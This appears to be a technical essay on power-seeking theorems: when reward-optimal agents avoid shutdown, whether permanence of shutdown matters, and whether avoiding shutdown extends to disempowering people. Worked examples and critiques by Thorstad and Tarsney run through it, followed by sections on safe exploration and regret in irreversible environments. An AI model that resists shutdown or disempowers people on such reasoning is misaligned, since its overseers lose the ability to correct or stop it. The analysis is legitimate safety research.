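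In the video game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with the rewards the agent received. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that has learned to reach the end ignores the coin and runs to the end.

The result concerns a state the agent never encountered in training. One action there leads with certainty to a terminal shutdown state, while others lead to other unfamiliar states, some of which the agent can revisit forever. No reward is negative. Since the rewards of unfamiliar states did not affect training, permuting them turns one training-compatible goal into another.

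Take an unfamiliar state x that the agent can keep revisiting. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to x, where a visit on the next step has weight 1, a visit on the step after that has weight γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, so above some threshold discount rate it exceeds 1. The proof compares two values:

value of shutting down = γ × R(shutdown)

value of revisiting x ≥ γ × R(x) × V

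If V is greater than 1 and shutting down is optimal, then R(shutdown) must be greater than R(x), except in the trivial case where every reachable reward is 0. Swapping the two rewards gives x the larger reward, which makes revisiting x better than shutting down.

The threshold depends on how soon the agent can reach x and how often it can return. If it first reaches x on step d and then returns every c steps, V = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ^c), which exceeds 1 when γ^(d−1) + γ^c > 1. If the agent can reach x in one step and stay there, any positive γ is enough. If it first reaches x on the eleventh step and can stay there, γ must exceed about 0.835. If it first reaches x on the eleventh step but can return only every ten steps, γ must exceed about 0.933.

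If n revisitable states have thresholds below the agent's discount rate, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n different permutations that favour avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown for n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals, which is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

The proof relies on shutdown being irreversible, because the value of shutting down then depends only on the off state's reward. If the agent could be restarted, that value would also include the rewards it receives afterward. Suppose operators restart the agent in the room with the highest reward, which it would otherwise need ten steps to reach. Shutting down can then be the best choice even if the off state has a reward of 0, and swapping the rewards of the off state and x may not change that choice.

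In some simple layouts, the share remains n/(n+1) even when the agent can leave the off state. If the agent can reach each of the n states in one step from either the starting state or the off state, and can stay in any of them, it prefers shutdown only when the off state has the highest reward of all. But avoiding a one-step shutdown then saves the agent at most one step's reward.

The result also depends on the convention that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose x gives a reward of 1 every tenth step, starting with the next step, while the off state has a reward of 0.2. Leaving aside the common factor γ, revisiting x is worth about 10.5. Shutting down is worth 0.2 if the agent collects the reward once, but 20 if it collects the reward at every later step, as in the model of Turner and colleagues. In the second case, shutdown can be optimal even though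 its reward is lower than x's, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown even more attractive. With recurring rewards, the simple swap therefore works for states where the agent can stay, but not for every state it can revisit.

Krakovna and Kramar make a further assumption about irreversibility, that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. They describe this as a large shift in circumstances and note that it holds in CoinRun. The assumption would fail if operators restarted the agent in familiar surroundings, where training has already constrained the rewards. They list this assumption, along with the random choice of goal, among those they would like future work to relax.

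### Is real shutdown permanent?

Turner and colleagues move from the theorems to the world in a few sentences. They imagine designers trying to deactivate an agent that has begun to misbehave. Average-optimal agents, they write, would generally prevent this "if physically possible". Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The system behaves as an optimal policy would for some reward function, or nearly so.
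2. It is farsighted enough for the loss from shutdown to outweigh the cost of preventing it.
3. Its reward function is not one of the minority for which being off is best.
4. If it stays on, it can secure other long-run outcomes that the theorems can compare with being off.
5. It has some way of preventing the shutdown.
6. Shutdown is permanent.

Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalise. The premise about the reward function has drawn more criticism. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent, so they show at most that designers should use some judgment. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still assume that training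 picks among those goals at random, and designers may be able to do better.

The premise about permanence is hard to assess because it concerns whether the original goal permanently loses its influence, which can happen even while the machine stays intact. If operators save a copy of a program, shut it down for the weekend and restart it unchanged on Monday, the shutdown is only a delay. If they retrain it before restarting, it will pursue a different goal. For the original reward function, this is much like a terminal state, because no later choice will serve it except by accident. Conversely, scrapping a machine rules out little if a copy with the same goal and abilities is running elsewhere.

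This makes the premise more plausible in the case Turner and colleagues describe than in ordinary use. Designers who deactivate a system because it misbehaves are unlikely to restart it unchanged, but technicians who switch it off for maintenance almost certainly will. The same system can therefore have a strong incentive to resist being shut down for misbehaving and almost none to resist being shut down for maintenance.

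Some opportunities may also disappear while the system is off. In the four-room example, suppose room C closes permanently unless the agent is on to prevent it. A shutdown followed by a guaranteed restart then leaves the agent with three rooms instead of four, and its POWER at γ = 1 falls from 4/5 to 3/4. The shutdown lowers the long-run average only in the 1/4 of draws where C is the best room. An agent can therefore have a lasting reason to avoid a temporary shutdown, though a much weaker one than if the shutdown were permanent.

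None of these theoretical papers reports an experiment that varies only whether an AI system is told its shutdown is permanent.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and they say elsewhere in the paper that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The theorems about terminal states don't involve other agents.

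In 2024, Thorstad objected that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for existential risk requires, a problem he calls "premise shifting". The argument must show that many kinds of agents are likely to pursue some values far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The theorems show at most that agents would keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank.

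In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance belongs later in the argument. It is a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try to disempower them.

Thorstad considers two arguments that might close the gap. The first is that agents need as many resources as possible to keep their options open. He replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people may also remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The second is that agents seek POWER, and that this is already dangerous. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

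Thorstad allows that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. A small example shows how permanence affects this possibility. Suppose there are eleven final outcomes with independent uniform rewards. One is staying off, five require people to be in control of their own affairs, and five don't. If the agent leaves people in control, they switch it off forever with probability p before it can settle. Its POWER at γ = 1 is then

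(1−p) × 11/12 + p × 1/2

If the agent disempowers people first, they can no longer switch it off, but only six outcomes remain and its POWER is 6/7. Leaving people in control gives it more POWER as long as p is below 1/7. If people always restart the agent unchanged, leaving them in control gives it a POWER of 11/12, which exceeds 6/7 regardless of the chance of shutdown. In this example, permanent shutdown is necessary but not sufficient for disempowerment to be the more POWER-seeking choice, because disempowerment is itself irreversible and rules out half of the other outcomes.

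Thorstad also turns the counting argument against itself by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states where the agent can stay, and three rooms lie outside it, the best state is in Dreamland for 99/102 of independent reward draws, or about 97%. By the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most agents should then enter Dreamland, although doing so is as irreversible as shutdown.

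Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by telling them about it. If agents would instead see that its states hardly differ in any way they care about, then counting states was always a poor guide to their behavior. Turner's essay suggests the reply that the count depends on how the agent encodes its states, and a real agent may not distinguish 99 ways of counting sheep. But that reply requires giving up the assumption that every assignment of rewards to the states deserves equal weight. The objection is strong against counting, but it does not affect the narrower point about irreversibility, since an agent that prefers some outside room to everything in Dreamland loses by entering if it can never leave.

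### Choices that no agent can revisit

In Tarsney's model, the agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and every path ends in a final outcome. No branch leads back to an earlier point, so every choice is irreversible. The agent can have any utility function over the final outcomes.

In this model, a shutdown followed by a restart is a branch on which the agent is off for a while and then makes further choices. Suppose the agent in the four rooms has a limit of ten moves, and the final outcome is the room it ends in. If operators switch it off at move three and restart it at move five, it can still finish in any of the four rooms. If they never restart it, only one outcome is left. The model therefore still distinguishes temporary from permanent shutdown, even though nothing in it can be undone, provided that the final outcomes don't record the interruption.

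Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose it. But many positions can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

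If an agent assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, ruling out the fourth gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others does better by making that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Predicting which position agents will tend to choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common. Real choices often have this form, since most close off some possibilities and leave others open.

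Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be easiest to predict in agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal. Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1 and it can gamble for absolute power, with the worst outcome if it fails. It should accept any risk of failure below 50% if its present prospects are worth 0.5, but only risks below 10% if they are worth 0.9. A permanent shutdown that the agent expects and dislikes would lower the value of its present prospects and so increase the risk it should accept, while a reliable restart would have the opposite effect.

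Tarsney thinks these results may be of little use in predicting what any agent will do in a world where many agents limit each other's power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when agents with many different goals would have reason to disempower others.

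## Learning the best policy where mistakes cannot be undone

All of these arguments assume that the agent knows where its actions lead, because the theorems describe policies that are optimal for a known MDP. An agent that starts without this knowledge has to learn by trial and error, and in an irreversible environment a single trial can permanently rule out the best outcome. The standard guarantees for such learners therefore assume a communicating or weakly communicating MDP, where no single step lowers the best achievable long-run average reward.

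### Regret and diameter

Regret measures what an agent loses by having to learn. If g is the optimal average reward and the agent collects r₁, r₂ and so on, its regret after T steps is

T × g − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent's average reward approaches g. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step.

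Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, bound the regret of the UCRL2 algorithm in terms of the diameter D of the MDP. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps. D is the largest of these expected times, and it is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. In version one of the four rooms, D is 1. If O has a door that opens with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, D is 1,000, the expected return time from O.

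UCRL2 works in episodes. At the start of each, it forms the set of all MDPs that fit the data so far, within a statistical margin. It picks the MDP in this set with the highest optimal average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. The agent gets high reward if this optimistic guess is right, and otherwise collects data that correct it. The episode ends when the agent has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

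When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 in an MDP with S states and A actions is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

This bound grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average loss goes to zero, though it can do so very slowly. For version one of the four rooms and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below T, the most that any agent could lose, only after about 1.4 million steps. With the door that opens once in 1,000 attempts, the bound is 1,000 times as large, and reaching the same guaranteed average loss takes over a million times as many steps. If O has no exit, D is infinite and the bound is useless. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP from which it needs up to D steps to return.

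*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) extends the guarantee to weakly communicating MDPs, which can have an infinite diameter because some states cannot be reached again after the agent leaves them. It replaces D with the span of the optimal bias. A state's bias is the total reward an optimal agent gains or loses, relative to g per step, by starting there, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. With the example rewards in version one, the span is 0.7, because an agent that starts in A instead of B loses 0.7 once.

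Bartlett and Tewari show how far the two measures can differ with an example in which an agent can move from a first state to a better second one with probability ε per step, and can never return. The diameter is infinite, but if the first state gives α less reward per step, the span is only α/ε. Their version also lets the agent stay in the first state forever, which strictly puts the example outside the weakly communicating class, but the figures are the same without that option.

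The regret bound for REGAL is proportional to H × S × √(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, where H is an upper limit on the span that the designer has to supply. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a variant that doesn't need H, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in the proof.

### Two doors

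An agent stands in a corridor with a left door and a right door. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, the other leads to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. The agent can also wait in the corridor and receive 0.5 per step. It knows all of this except which door leads to which room, and it learns nothing by waiting.

The optimal average reward is 1 under both arrangements. Leaving aside the first step, an agent that picks the good door has no regret, and one that picks the bad door has a regret of T. If the agent goes left with probability q and right otherwise, its expected regret is (1−q)T when the left door is good and qT when the right door is good. These add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. Waiting doesn't help, because each step in the corridor adds 0.5 to the regret under both arrangements. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of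 at least T/2 under at least one arrangement.

If the rooms had exits, the agent could try the left door, see what reward the room gives and come back if necessary. At worst it would lose 1 in the bad room and 0.5 in the corridor on the way back, for a total of 1.5.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't neglect it or risk trying it. An average-optimal policy opens the good door under both arrangements only because optimality is defined for a given MDP. A learner doesn't know the MDP but can still act sensibly on its beliefs. If it is right to be 90% confident in the left door, going left has an expected regret of T/10, but it can't get that confidence by testing the doors.

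Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from the states it has reached. By this measure, an agent in the bad room incurs no further regret, since all its actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues reject the measure for high-stakes uses because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

### Exploring without a guaranteed way back

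Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL, a variant of UCRL2 that they describe as efficient in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. They do assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The result therefore covers states that the agent can never enter, but not states that it can enter and never leave. In version two of the four rooms, the assumption fails when the agent starts in A, B or C, because it can reach O and cannot get back from there to its starting state.

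Unreachable states cause problems for learning algorithms. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states in the description can't be reached from any starting position. An ordinary optimistic learner assumes unvisited states have the highest possible reward and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows linearly. TUCRL stops assuming an action can lead to an unvisited state once it has tried the action often enough without getting there, though it occasionally reconsiders.

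The learner has to reconsider whether a move is possible because no finite record proves that it is impossible. Fruit and colleagues describe a state where one action leads to a better state with an unknown probability ε. The optimal average reward is 1 if ε is positive and 1/2 if it is zero. They prove that if a learner finds the better state reasonably quickly whenever it can be reached, its regret can't slow to logarithmic growth when ε is zero.

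The agent faces the same uncertainty about exits. Suppose an agent in O has tried the door 1,000 times without success. Even if the door opens on average once in a million attempts, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is 99.9%. At γ = 1, O has less POWER than the other rooms if the door never opens, but not if it opens once in a million attempts. The agent would need millions of attempts to tell these cases apart.

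Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents in environments much more general than finite MDPs. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected return approaches the best still possible given its history. They prove that such an agent must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a point where nearly maximal reward is guaranteed forever, since it could then stop exploring.

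In version two of the four rooms, a learner that tries every move eventually enters O and stays there, whatever its reward function, because O has no exit. The missing exit also gives most optimal agents a reason to stay out of O. It is unclear how far the general theory extends to very farsighted learners. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs a strongly asymptotically optimal agent for bounded horizons in all computable environments, but leaves open whether one can exist for unbounded horizons.

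A more cautious learner explores only where it can return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough for the usual guarantees to apply. They call a policy safe if it keeps the agent able to return, and show that working with the full set of safe policies is NP-hard. Their efficient algorithm searches only part of that set, so it is safe but may miss the best policy. It explored better than classical methods in tests that included Martian terrain. In the corridor with two doors, an agent under this restriction opens neither door and earns 0.5 forever, so it avoids the trap but still has regret T/2.

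An agent also needs to recognise danger before reaching it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a statistical model that predicts conditions at unvisited places from nearby measurements. A rover using this method explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach around a crater. A version that didn't check for a safe way back soon reached a position with no safe path to its next target and explored little.

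### Asking for help

In the two-door corridor, one truthful answer solves the problem. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what he or she would do in the current state. They measure regret against the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting state. They prove that an algorithm can make both the agent's average regret and its rate of asking go to zero, even when the MDP has irreversible steps and infinitely many states.

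With infinitely many states, the agent may never see the same one twice, so it has to use what it learned in similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that this knowledge becomes less reliable as the states become less alike. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a state grows. If a state takes n numbers to describe, the regret bound grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the guaranteed average regret then takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about 4 million times for n = 10.

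Vanessa Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for finite state spaces, with γ approaching 1. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, her agent can approach optimal reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Her method assumes a finite number of hypotheses about the environment.

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, who need not be optimal. An agent that copies the mentor in opening the bad door has no regret. If the mentor would accept a permanent shutdown, an agent that does the same also has no regret, even if staying on would have earned it more. A learner can therefore satisfy this guarantee without showing the tendency that the theorems attribute to optimal policies.

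Help can also come after the mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't pick it up. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the agent enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. The paper calls these states "irreversible", but if someone always puts the object back, the agent can leave them in the MDP that includes the helper.

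### Learning somewhere else first

The two-door argument assumes an agent with one life and no outside information. An agent that practises in a simulator can enter the bad room, return to the corridor after a reset and try the other door, so irreversibility doesn't prevent it from finding the optimal policy. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) presents algorithms that find the optimal policy this way for any finite MDP. They need the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each action, but they don't need the transition probabilities in advance.

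Yu and Heidt's basic method first uses the graph to divide the MDP into communicating parts and transient states. It then learns the best average reward within each part and determines whether the agent should stay there or leave, and by which exit. Yu and Heidt prove that the method almost surely finds an average-optimal policy after a finite time, but this guarantee does not limit the reward lost during learning. The data may come from a simulator or from several agents, and they note that a single run may not visit every relevant part of the MDP.

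Prior knowledge can also substitute for outside help. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), some results that don't rely on outside help assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes the costs of unsafe actions and returns to the start at regular intervals. An agent could also learn what is behind a door from a sign on it, without going through.

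An agent doesn't need a fully optimal policy to avoid a permanent shutdown. It only needs to know that shutdown is permanent, that the agent can prevent it, and that staying on leads to something better. A few sentences of instruction could supply this knowledge. This is a strong reply to anyone who would dismiss the power-seeking theorems because irreversible environments are hard to learn by trial and error.

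The reply does make the argument depend partly on the agent's information. If a simulator wrongly gives the bad square in the 11-square grid an exit, an agent trained there may take one of the two shortest routes through that square and get stuck in the real one, which has no exit. Plaut and colleagues also argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their training didn't cover. In communicating environments, the regret bounds support the premise that a learner becomes nearly optimal, but no single step there does lasting harm. Where steps can do lasting harm, that premise depends on simulation, instruction or some other source of knowledge about the steps that the agent can't safely test.

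### POWER for agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues recognise that ability depends on knowledge. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but they note that it seems wrong to say this gives a person the power to win. In an appendix, they define a version of POWER for limited agents. It uses a function, pol, that returns the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function and discount rate, rather than the optimal one. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. The measure averages that policy's normalised value, starting from the agent's next state.

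Their example has five terminal states. Going left gives access to two of them, with about half of the actions there leading to each. Going right gives access to the other three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number, and all the other actions lead to the third. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an optimal agent's POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can secure only the third state on the right, so its POWER there is 1/2, which is less than on the left. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 on both sides.

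By this measure, the loss from an irreversible step in version two of the four rooms depends on what the agent knows. An agent in A that knows only how to stay there has a POWER of 1/2 at γ = 1, the same as in O, so it loses nothing on average by entering O. If it can also reach B and stay there, the loss is 1/6. Adding C raises the loss to 1/4, and it reaches the full 0.3 only when the agent can choose among all four rooms.
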